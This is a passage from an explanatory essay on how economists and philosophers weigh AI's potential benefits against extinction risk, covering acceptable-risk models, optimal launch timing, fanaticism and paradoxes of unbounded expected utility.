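Jones assumes that without AI, growth is 2 percent and the discount rate D is 2 percent. If γ is 2, then ū is 7 and total utility U is 350 − 25, or 325. An AI that immediately made consumption infinite would remove the 25 and raise U to 350. Ordinary growth would already provide 93 percent of that, so even infinite consumption justifies an existential risk of only 7 percent.

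Jones gives the highest acceptable risk for several cases. In the last two columns, AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite consumption, longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

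With a γ of exactly 1 or less, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption.

For γ of 2 or 3, doubling people's lifespans matters far more than making them infinitely rich. Halving the death rate lowers D from 2 to 1.5 percent, which raises the discounted future, 1/D, from 50 years to 67. That gain of a third is enough to compensate for a 25 percent chance of losing everything. Extra years are "in the same units" as the risk, as Jones puts it, and they aren't subject to the limit on how much a person can benefit from consumption in any one year.

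Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. Jones lowers impatience until D is 0.55 percent without AI, or 0.05 percent if AI halves the death rate, and considers infinite consumption with a γ of 2. The acceptable risk then falls from 7 to 3 percent if AI doesn't lengthen lives, because there is more future to lose, but rises from 30 to 91 percent if AI halves the death rate.

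Part of that jump comes from the model's constant birth rate, which means that fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. Jones also tries a version with no discounting and a fixed number of births each year, so doubling lifespans doubles the population, which then stops growing. The acceptable risk in that version is still 50 percent.

### More people instead of richer people

Bounded utility limits how much one person can gain, but the planner adds up utilities, and nothing in the model limits the number of people. In a forum post named after the paper, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, Houlden (2024) shows what this does to the first model. If the population grows at rate n while the AI runs, the stopping rule becomes

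v(c) = g/(δ − n).

Population growth therefore cancels out risk one for one. With a γ of 2, the planner stopped after four and a half years and accepted a 4 percent risk. If the AI also adds half a percent a year to the population, the planner runs it for 11 years and accepts a 10 percent risk. If it adds a full percent, the planner never turns it off, even though humanity would have less than a 1 percent chance of lasting 500 years. An AI that lets the world support far more people, or digital minds that count as people, could bring back the runaway valuations that a high γ was supposed to prevent.

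Houlden also relaxes Jones's assumption that the economy stops growing when the AI is off. With 2 percent background growth, a planner with nearly logarithmic utility runs the AI for 15 years instead of 37, which lowers the accepted risk from 31 to 14 percent. As with counterfactual value, this correction accounts for the growth people would have had anyway.

A pause for safety work is sometimes worthwhile too. Houlden considers an AI that brings 30 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk, and supposes that six months of safety work would lower that risk by a twentieth or a tenth. The pause raises the value of the future by up to 3.3 percent if utility is close to logarithmic and either the discount rate is low or the safety work achieves the larger reduction. In the other cases, the pause slightly lowers the value of the future.

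The ceiling on utility, ū, may not be fixed. Houlden mentions the economist Philip Trammell's point that someone with unlimited wealth can live better today than they could have a thousand years ago, because there are better things to buy. If AI invents still better ones, ū rises. In Jones's second model, if γ is 2 and an AI that brings infinite consumption also doubles ū from 7 to 14, the acceptable risk rises from 7 percent to 54 percent.

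### Is extinction just everyone's death?

Jones's planner treats a certainty that 10 percent of people die the same as a 10 percent chance that everyone dies, because each person faces the same risk either way. Jones acknowledges that many people would consider the second much worse, and that the acceptable risks might then be lower.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, give one reason to treat individual death and human extinction differently. People who care about their descendants can partly or even fully make up for their own mortality by having children, but having children is no protection against extinction. If that is right, longer lives do not fully compensate for a risk to the species, and the values in the last two columns of Jones's table are too high. Growiec and Prettner also find that people who expect extinction become more impatient, which weakens their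 incentive to prevent it.

The choice of γ matters less when deciding whether to spend money on safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that someone will build the AI. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than the country's yearly output per person. In the paper's main case, AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction after ten years, and spending could remove at most half of that risk. The best policy in that case is to spend 15.8 percent of national income on safety every year during those ten years, even if future generations are given no weight.

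The share depends on a guess about how well safety spending works. Jones assumes that spending a full year's national income would remove half of the removable risk, but nobody has data on that. If the spending achieved nothing, the right amount would be zero. Still, in most of the cases Jones tried, it was worth spending at least 1 percent of income. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about underinvestment in safety, including with log utility. This makes sense because a planner who sees more value in a good AI future will accept more risk to reach it, but also loses more if the attempt fails.

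### Bostrom's case for people now alive

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* measures the benefit in years of life and counts only people who already exist. It compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, since everyone now alive will otherwise die within decades. In its simplest calculation, people live another 1,400 years on average if superintelligence goes well and another 40 without it, so developing it raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97 percent. If life afterwards is also ten times as good, the threshold rises to 99.7 percent.

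But the real choice is usually about when to launch, and waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ the death rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and r the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk that the launch kills everyone. (This r has nothing to do with returns to research.) The best time to launch is when that risk has fallen to

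(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r),

or immediately if it is already lower. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and people should launch once the risk is below 19 percent. Beyond that point, ordinary deaths during another year of waiting cost more than the extra safety is worth. If safety work halves the risk each year, it pays to wait until the risk is down to 3.4 percent.

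Bostrom calculates these waiting times without discounting:

| Risk removed per year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and safety work is neither hopelessly slow nor very fast.

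A larger benefit from success hardly changes the best time to launch. If success made people immortal instead of giving them 1,400 years, the threshold would still round to 19 percent. People who die while waiting lose the benefit, as do people killed by the launch, so its size appears on both sides of the comparison and nearly cancels out. Even an enormous estimate of what the first system is worth is therefore little help in deciding whether to hurry.

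Other assumptions matter more. When the risk starts at 50 percent and safety work reduces it by only 1 percent a year, people should launch at once if all years of life count equally. If they discount the future at 3 percent a year, they should wait 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, they should again launch at once. And if each additional year of life is worth a little less than the one before, they should wait about four years.

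For that last step, Bostrom applies CRRA utility to years of life, with a γ of 0.26, a typical value in health economics research. This γ is much lower than the values Jones prefers for consumption, and with it the value of a longer life can grow without limit. If everyone lived for exactly the average time, using this γ would lower the 97 percent threshold only to about 93 percent.

Someone who thinks a life is complete at around 70 would disagree and want to wait much longer. Bostrom replies that extra years seem unattractive now because old age brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. Even today, in a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. That is decent evidence that life stays valuable past 80, but it doesn't show how valuable the eight-hundredth year would be.

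In a more detailed version, safety work goes fastest just after the system is built, when researchers can first test it, so the best plan is often to build it quickly and pause for some months or a few years before releasing it. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable, so giving extra weight to the worst off tends to shorten the wait. Bostrom adds that badly designed pauses could backfire, for example by moving the work to the military or letting a hardware overhang build up.

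### Do the assumptions fix the answer?

If only people now alive count, extinction can't take away more than about 40 years of life per person, because that is all they have left. Almost any risk of extinction then looks acceptable for a possible gain of 1,360 years. The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion depends mostly on leaving out everyone who might live later.

The go/no-go calculation changes if people also place a value on humanity's survival equal to F extra years of their own lives. If humanity survives whenever nobody launches the system, launching is worthwhile when (1 − x)(1,400 + F) is more than 40 + F, where x is the chance that the system kills everyone.

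| Value of humanity's survival (F) | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 0 years | 97% |
| 1,400 years | 49% |
| 10,000 years | 12% |
| 1 million years | 0.14% |

Jones's 2025 paper also has a term for future people, but sets it to zero in the main case. This makes its conclusion more cautious, since counting future people would only strengthen the case for spending on safety. The same omission makes the conclusion of Bostrom's paper less cautious.

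In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström objects strongly to counting only existing people. He finds this restriction especially surprising from Bostrom, whose earlier work helped found the view that the far future matters most. He also doubts that Bostrom's paper describes what existing people want. He thinks most would probably reject even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. Because a planner can calculate what is good for people without asking them, Häggström would require consent from a solid majority of the world's population.

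Häggström cites no survey to support the guess about 1 percent, but the point about consent doesn't depend on it. The simplest model also leaves out how the years are shared. Bostrom notes that the risk could be read as the expected fraction of humanity that dies. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 95 percent of people would pass the test, because the other 5 percent would gain enough years to raise the average.

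Bostrom presents the paper as one perspective among several and says that it doesn't imply any particular policy. Bostrom had also planned to analyze the timing from the viewpoint of all future generations, but left that for work that "might never get done". So the paper is best read as a good answer to a conditional question, and quoting the 97 percent without the condition misuses it.

### Which γ is right?

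In *The AI Dilemma*, the published version of the 2023 paper, Jones (2024) asks under what conditions society should continue or stop, and the models are well suited to that kind of question. In these models, once γ is 2 or more, learning whether AI brings 10 percent growth or infinite growth is worth much less than learning whether it lengthens lives, but the choice of γ has to come from outside the models.

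Economists estimate γ from choices such as how people save, insure and invest. These choices rarely involve more than a modest change in consumption, and over that range the utility curves for different values of γ are hard to tell apart. If consumption rises by 10 percent, log c increases by 0.095 and 1 − 1/c by 0.091. If it rises 3.3 million-fold, log c increases by 15 and 1 − 1/c by 1. Nobody has lived through a change that large, so economists can only extrapolate the part of the curve that matters most for an intelligence explosion.

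Another way to choose γ is to judge each value by what it implies. Jones finds it unappealing that a planner with log utility would accept near-certain extinction for a chance at infinite consumption, and considers this consistent with economists' preference for a γ above 1. But a planner with a γ of 3 would turn down unlimited consumption for everyone, forever, to avoid a 3 percent risk of extinction. Someone who finds that unappealing could use the same reasoning to argue for a lower γ.

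## Expected value when there is no upper limit

If γ is 1 or less, or if an AI can keep adding people as well as making them richer, the value of a good outcome has no upper limit. The expected value can then be infinite even if every possible outcome has a finite value, as in the St. Petersburg paradox, a coin-tossing problem that mathematicians noticed three centuries ago.

In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins 2^n dollars if that takes n tosses. The chance of needing exactly n tosses is 1/2^n, so the expected value is

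½ × $2 + ¼ × $4 + ⅛ × $8 + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …

The sum is infinite, although half of all players win only $2 and one in 512 wins more than $1,000. If the bank can pay no more than 2^40 dollars (about $1.1 trillion), the game is worth $41. Making the bank a million times as rich raises the game's value by only about $20.

Pascal's mugging, a newer puzzle due to Yudkowsky, replaces the coin with a stranger's promise. Suppose the stranger asks for $5 and promises to save 10^20 lives by some unexplained power, and you think there is one chance in 10^15 that this is true. The expected gain is then 100,000 lives for $5. You could give such a large promise even less belief, but the stranger can raise the offer to 10^40 lives by changing a single digit. The expected gain then rises unless the new promise is at least 10^20 times less believable.

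Both puzzles depend on how fast value grows compared with how fast probability shrinks. Suppose you have an endless list of hypotheses, each half as likely as the one before.

| Value of each hypothesis, relative to the one before | Contribution of the 1st | Of the 10th | Of the 100th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.75 | 0.06 | almost 0 | 3 |
| 2 times | 1 | 1 | 1 | infinite |
| 3 times | 1.5 | 58 | 4 × 10^17 | infinite |

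In the top row, the first ten hypotheses supply 94 percent of the total, so it is safe to ignore the rest. In the bottom row, the hundredth hypothesis has less than one chance in 10^30 of being true, yet it adds more to the total than the first 90 combined. A decision based on that total therefore depends mainly on the least likely hypotheses.

### Unlimited growth as one hypothesis among many

The growth model dA/dt = kA^p fits this pattern. In the earlier example, capability after 20 years was finite with p = 0.9 or 1 but infinite with p = 1.1. If value is proportional to capability, any nonzero probability of p = 1.1 makes the expected value infinite, however likely the finite cases are. Someone who gives p = 1.1 a one-in-a-trillion chance gets the same result as someone who gives it a 90 percent chance.

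Ruling out the infinite case doesn't help. Suppose someone is certain that p is below 1.1 but considers every value from 0.9 up to 1.1 equally likely.

| p | Capability after 20 years |
|---|---|
| 1.09 | about 10^11 |
| 1.099 | about 10^20 |
| 1.0999 | about 10^30 |

In each row, p is ten times closer to 1.1 than in the last, so the chance that p is at least that close is ten times smaller, but capability is more than a billion times larger. Expected capability is therefore infinite, even though every possible outcome is finite. Ord's theorem shows that if every round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, capability can't become infinite by any given date, but that minimum doesn't limit how large capability could eventually become.

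Published forecasts stay finite because they cap growth, and the expected value then depends heavily on where the cap is set. Davidson and Houlden allow for 6 to 16 tenfold improvements in software. If every figure in that range were equally likely, the top tenth of the range would account for 90 percent of the expected improvement.

People can easily use the same arithmetic to argue for funding. One forum post argues for rushing to build safe AI before self-replicating nanobots kill everyone. It multiplies 10^52 future lives by a 10^−40 probability that the effort prevents extinction, which gives a trillion lives. At $3,000 per life saved, that justifies spending $3 quadrillion, or up to 30 years of world output.

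The author was joking. The post opens with a catchphrase from Sonic the Hedgehog and ends by asking for $1 million a year, preferably in a Swiss bank account, on the grounds that the author has at least one chance in 10^48 of building the AI within twenty years. In the comments, the author turns serious to criticize people who judge their own forecasting records, then asks for the money again. The joke works because the expected value of the request exceeds its cost. One chance in 10^48 of saving 10^52 lives is worth 10,000 lives, or $30 million, and twenty years of funding would cost $20 million. Nobody has evidence to distinguish a probability of 10^−40 from one of 10^−48, but the choice between them changes the expected value by a factor of 100 million.

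### Delay and extinction on a cosmic scale

The enormous numbers of future lives come from serious work such as *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), which estimates what humanity loses by settling the universe late. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 stars. With technology that engineers have at least outlined, each star might power 10^42 calculations a second, and a human brain does perhaps 10^17. That would be enough to run 10^38 human minds at once, so a century of delay would lose about 10^38 lives, or 10^29 a second. If only biological humans count, and each star supports ten billion of them, the loss is still more than ten trillion lives a second.

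Bostrom concluded that utilitarians who want as many good lives as possible should put safety first, even though this sounds like an argument for hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, while our actions might change the date of settlement by years or decades. If the resources last a billion years, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth as much as arriving ten million years earlier. EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* points out that many authors now use "astronomical waste" for the cost of never expanding at all. That meaning fits Bostrom's conclusion better than the original one does.

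On the same billion-year scale, finishing the first advanced AI six months sooner is worth as much as raising the chance of survival by one in two billion. If hurrying adds even one in a million to the risk of extinction, it does 2,000 times as much harm as good.

The speed of self-improvement can still matter enormously, but almost entirely because it affects safety and control. Fast self-improvement may leave too little time to notice a flaw, or give one developer permanent control. Getting advanced AI earlier could also make the future safer by ending some other danger. Suppose humanity otherwise faces a 0.1 percent risk of extinction each year, and a safe AI would remove it. Getting that AI six months sooner adds about 0.05 percentage points to the chance of survival, which is worth a million times more than the six months themselves.

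The ten-million-year figure assumes that humanity eventually becomes very safe. If a yearly risk of 0.1 percent continued forever, civilization would last 1,000 years on average, and a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival would be worth only ten years of earlier arrival. Bostrom also noted in 2003 that safety does not automatically come first if only people alive now count.

### The case for accepting extreme conclusions

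Some philosophers think a one in 10^40 chance should decide a choice if the payoff is large enough. This seems absurd, but they think the alternatives are worse.

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine someone on their deathbed who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade looks like an excellent deal because it multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance of getting them by only a tenth of a percent. After 693 trades, the ticket is about as likely to fail as to work. After 50,000, it is good for 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and the person dies that night.

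A theory of how to value gambles can imply that the whole series of trades is worth accepting, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. It can imply that one of the trades should be rejected no matter how much the devil offers, which they call timidity. Or it can imply that a series of improvements need not end with something better than it began with. They find all three hard to accept.

Recklessness is almost the same as fanaticism, which Wilkinson (2020) argues for in *In defense of fanaticism*. A fanatic holds that, however tiny a probability is, there is some finite good so large that this chance of it is better than a modest good that is guaranteed. In Wilkinson's example, a donor can give $2,000 either to a charity that is certain to prevent a death from malaria or to one that studies whether positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future, could run human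 minds. The chance that the research donation leads to infinitely many happy lives is perhaps one in 10^100, and Wilkinson concludes that the donor should fund the research.

Wilkinson grants that this is deeply counterintuitive but thinks our intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as when the rate was 1 in a million. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss.

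Wilkinson then argues that rejecting fanaticism leads to even stranger results. Doubling the value of every outcome in two gambles presumably shouldn't change which one you prefer. But anyone who rejects fanaticism must either give up this rule or accept that, somewhere on the scale of probabilities, a chance of a trivial good is at least as good as an imperceptibly lower chance of an astronomical one.

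The most surprising argument concerns the ancient Indus Valley, about which archaeologists still know little. Suppose you would rather save one life for certain than take a one-in-a-million chance of saving any number of lives, however large. Suppose you also care about the total good in all of history, and are unsure how much good or bad happened in the Indus Valley.

1. If that uncertainty is wide enough, and very extreme possibilities are likely enough, one extra life hardly changes the chance that history's total reaches any particular level.
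2. The one-in-a-million chance of an enormous prize changes it more. For every level, the gamble is then at least as likely to reach it as the safe choice is, and for some levels it is more likely.
3. Almost everyone agrees that such a gamble is better, so you should take it.
4. But if you first learned what had happened in the Indus Valley, you would choose the safe option, whatever the answer turned out to be.

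You would therefore be making a choice you know you would reject if you knew more. The weak point of this argument is its first step. An even chance that your estimate is off by more than a million lives would be enough uncertainty here, but only if extreme values are far more likely than in a bell curve of any width. Wilkinson cites an argument by the philosopher Christian Tarsney that our uncertainty about life on other planets roughly follows such a distribution.

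*Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) shows that completely rejecting fanaticism conflicts with three modest principles, one of which is that any outcome could be better or worse. An argument for fanaticism based on this result needs further assumptions and supports only a weak version of the view.

Beckstead and Thomas are less willing to accept recklessness, because it has strange results of its own. A reckless player values the St Petersburg game above any prize it can give, so they would trade whatever they won for a new game, even though the two games were equally good before the first one was played. Reckless people also become obsessed with infinity. If our descendants were reckless and almost certain that nobody can create infinite value, they would probably still spend nearly all their resources searching for a way to create it instead of building a superb finite utopia, and would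 go on doing so as long as any doubt remained.

### Results against unbounded utility

Other results suggest that a person with unbounded utility may have no consistent way to choose. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an agent that gives some probability to every hypothesis a computer program can express, as some theoretical models of an ideal AI do. Longer programs are typically less likely, and the proof compares how fast their probability falls with how fast the numbers they can produce grow.

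1. Lengthening a program by two characters (16 bits) divides its probability by about 65,000.
2. Two more characters can turn 9^9, a number with nine digits, into 9^(9^9), which has about 370 million digits. In general, the largest number that programs of a given length can produce grows faster than any formula a computer can evaluate.
3. For each such number, there is a hypothesis that fits everything the agent has seen so far and then leads to an outcome at least that good or that bad.
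4. For infinitely many of these hypotheses, the probability multiplied by the size of the utility is therefore at least 1. A sum with infinitely many terms of that size never settles on a finite value.

More evidence doesn't help, because the troublesome hypotheses are consistent with all of it. De Blanc concludes that a computable utility function always has a finite expected value only if it is bounded. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) extends the result to agents that act repeatedly and judge outcomes by what they perceive. An agent could avoid the problem by considering fewer hypotheses, but it would then have to give some computable possibilities a probability of exactly zero.

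Christiano (2022), in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, reached a contradiction without assuming anything about computers, or even that people maximize expected utility. Suppose there are prizes worth 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on without end. A lottery pays nothing with probability ½, 1 with probability ¼, 3 with probability ⅛, 9 with probability 1/16, and so on. Now improve every part of it:

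- Replace the outcome of nothing with an even chance of nothing or 1.
- Replace the prize of 1 with an even chance of nothing or 3.
- Replace the prize of 3 with an even chance of nothing or 9, and continue in the same way.

Each replacement is better than what it replaces, so the new lottery should be better than the old one. But the chance of winning 1 is now half of ½, or ¼. The chance of winning 3 is half of ¼, or ⅛, the chance of winning 9 is half of ⅛, or 1/16, and the chance of winning nothing is again ½. These are the same chances as in the old lottery, which contradicts the conclusion that the new one is better.

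The proof relies on an endless series of prizes, each more than twice as good as the last, and a rule that improving every part of a lottery improves the whole. Several commenters on Christiano's post preferred to keep unbounded utility and either apply that rule only to lotteries with finitely many parts or admit only lotteries in which extreme outcomes are unlikely enough for the expected value to converge. Christiano replied that the expected value already seems to diverge under our actual uncertainty about the number of happy people in the universe. On that view, the paradox affects real decisions, not only contrived games.

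### When losses are unlimited too

An unsafe AI could do harm on the same scale as a safe one could do good. Suppose more powerful AIs are less and less likely, and alternate between successes and disasters, with values of +1, −3, +9, −27 and so on, and probabilities of ½, ¼, ⅛, 1/16 and so on. Multiplying each value by its probability gives

0.5 − 0.75 + 1.125 − 1.6875 + …

If we pair each success with the disaster after it, every pair is negative, starting with −0.25 and −0.56, so the prospect is worse than nothing. If we instead set aside the first success and pair each disaster with the success after it, every pair is positive, starting with 0.375 and 0.84, so the prospect is better than nothing. Christiano proves a general version of this for cases where both gains and losses are unlimited. The proof uses the rule that a lottery is better than some fixed outcome if every part of it is,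 which is weaker than the rule used in the first paradox. Christiano would find it jarring to give up even this weaker rule. In de Blanc's setting, expected utility is likewise undefined when both gains and losses are unlimited.

The philosopher Derek Leben (2020) faces this problem in *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*. He treats human extinction as an infinite loss and supposes that it could plausibly result either from building superintelligent AI or from lacking it when we need it. He says the two infinite losses cancel, so the ordinary benefits of AI decide the matter and we should build it.

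Infinity minus infinity has no definite value, so two infinite losses don't cancel out. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20 percent with AI and 1 percent without it. If extinction costs some finite amount L, building the AI adds an expected loss of 0.19L, which grows with L. If the two risks are reversed, building the AI reduces the expected loss by 0.19L. Treating L as infinite discards this comparison of probabilities, which is what we most need to know.

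*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) has a related result about programs that design their successors. Even if nearly all the programs settle at the same high fitness, a small chance of a single catastrophic program can drive expected utility to minus infinity. Expected utility settles at a finite value if average utility is bounded and changes smoothly with fitness. If fitness has no upper limit, guaranteeing a finite value requires further assumptions.

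### What the remedies cost

The joke about $3 quadrillion is a useful test of the proposed remedies. It started from a 10^−40 chance of saving 10^52 lives.

| Remedy | Expected value, in lives |
|---|---|
| None | 10^12 |
| Utility levels off at the value of a trillion lives | 10^−28 |
| Ignore any chance below one in a million | 0 |
| Divide the probability by the number of lives at stake | 10^−40 |
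| Count only the Virgo Supercluster, for a billion years | 10^5 |

A ceiling on utility is the only remedy here that blocks both de Blanc's and Christiano's proofs without changing how we assign or use probabilities. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarizes an argument for a ceiling by the economist Robert Aumann. Without one, Aumann argues, you should give up a long and happy life for any chance at a prize, however small the chance, if the prize were good enough.

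Putting an upper limit on value leads to timid choices. Suppose ten billion happy years already bring a person very close to the limit. One coin gives ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Another gives 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. Beckstead and Thomas point out that the person may have to choose the first coin, because the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra happy years. If the limit applies to the whole universe, our choices also depend on strangers we can never meet. For example, if distant galaxies already contain enough happy people, ending extreme poverty on Earth would be worth almost nothing.

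Using a ceiling also means choosing how high to set it and what it covers. For Jones's planner with a γ of 2, each person's well-being in a year has a ceiling, but the number of people does not. A ceiling at 10^52 lives would meet de Blanc's condition and leave the $3 quadrillion figure unchanged.

Doubt about whether value has an upper limit can bring the problem back. Suppose you are 99 percent sure that it does. If you weigh moral theories as you weigh other uncertain claims, your overall utility function is a weighted sum of a bounded function and an unbounded one, so it is unbounded. Beckstead and Thomas regard this as a serious problem for that approach to moral uncertainty, though the approach is a natural one.

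In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested ignoring tiny probabilities. But any outcome is improbable if we describe it in enough detail, and we can divide most risks into parts. Suppose a laboratory ignores any probability below one in a million and can adopt a thousand safety checks, each of which lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in ten million. It would judge each check worthless on its own, even though together they would lower the risk by one in ten thousand.

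Beckstead and Thomas revise the rule to ignore only the extreme ends of the whole range of outcomes, except to break ties. The revised rule no longer depends on how we describe each outcome, but its threshold is still arbitrary. If the threshold is 0.00001, the rule still ranks a 0.000011 chance of a large enough prize above any guaranteed outcome.

The philosopher Bradley Monton argues that we can ignore tiny chances because we live only once. Expected value is a good guide for someone who takes the same gamble again and again, but nobody lives long enough to expect a one-in-a-trillion gamble to pay off. Wilkinson replies that very many people make such choices in moral matters, so some of the gambles will succeed. That reply works better for donations than for launching a superintelligence, which humanity might be able to do only once.

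A sceptical prior makes large claims less believable. If 10^40 people exist, very few of them can be in a position to decide the fate of all the others, so the chance that you are one of them is about one in 10^40. Promising to save more lives then doesn't raise the expected value of the stranger's offer. Commenters on Christiano's post call this a "leverage penalty" and disagree about it. One reply is that a universe with room for one such decision also has room for vast numbers of people making similar ordinary choices, and the combined stakes of those choices would be just as large.

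The penalty is also hard to overcome even when it should be overcome. Even if we really do live at the moment that decides whether 10^38 people will exist, believing it would take evidence as striking as 126 heads in a row from a coin we had thought was fair. Good evidence about a particular AI system could look quite ordinary and fall far short of that.

Physical limits could keep every expected value finite without a new theory of value. One commenter on Christiano's post suggests that only finitely many things can happen within the part of the universe we could ever affect, because a given region can hold only a limited amount of data. The expected values would still be enormous. At 10^38 lives a century, the Virgo Supercluster could support 10^45 lives over a billion years, so even one chance in 10^30 of securing that future is worth 10^15 lives, over 100,000 times the number of people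 alive today. And unless we are completely certain that our physics is right, an infinite future still has some probability.

Beckstead and Thomas discuss one reason this may matter less in practice. Whatever helps our descendants survive and flourish probably also gives them the best chance of finding infinite value, if it exists. We would then favor much the same policies for now whether or not we counted infinite value. The reasons would still be peculiar, since the main point of preventing climate change would be to preserve a tiny chance of infinite value.

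### Probabilities that are not tiny

People who work on AI safety often reply that none of this applies to them, because the probabilities they have in mind are far higher than 10^−40. Published figures support them. Davidson and Houlden put the chance of a major speed-up at about 60 percent once AI does all the research. The risk of disaster is 1 percent in Jones's main case for safety spending and 75 percent in Gan's race. Some of these are assumptions rather than forecasts, but caring about a 1 percent chance of disaster doesn't require fanaticism, since people insure their houses against smaller risks.

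A risk of that size matters even if we count only the eight billion people alive today. A 1 percent chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths among them. Jones's case for safety spending also didn't depend on future generations.

A single person's effect on the risk may still be tiny. A researcher who lowers it by one in a hundred million saves, on average, 80 people now alive. That probability resembles a voter's chance of deciding an election more than it resembles the stranger's promise, because many researchers each help a little to reduce a large risk. But the comparison depends on the estimate of one in a hundred million, and a researcher has much less evidence for that number than past elections give a voter for theirs.

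The reply is enough to justify taking AI risk seriously, but it doesn't solve the problem with estimates of the first system's total value. Suppose an intelligence explosion has a 10 percent chance of happening and, if it happens, a one in a billion chance of having no ceiling. Ten percent is not a tiny probability, but if value is unbounded, the system's expected value still depends entirely on the one in ten billion chance that an explosion happens and has no ceiling.
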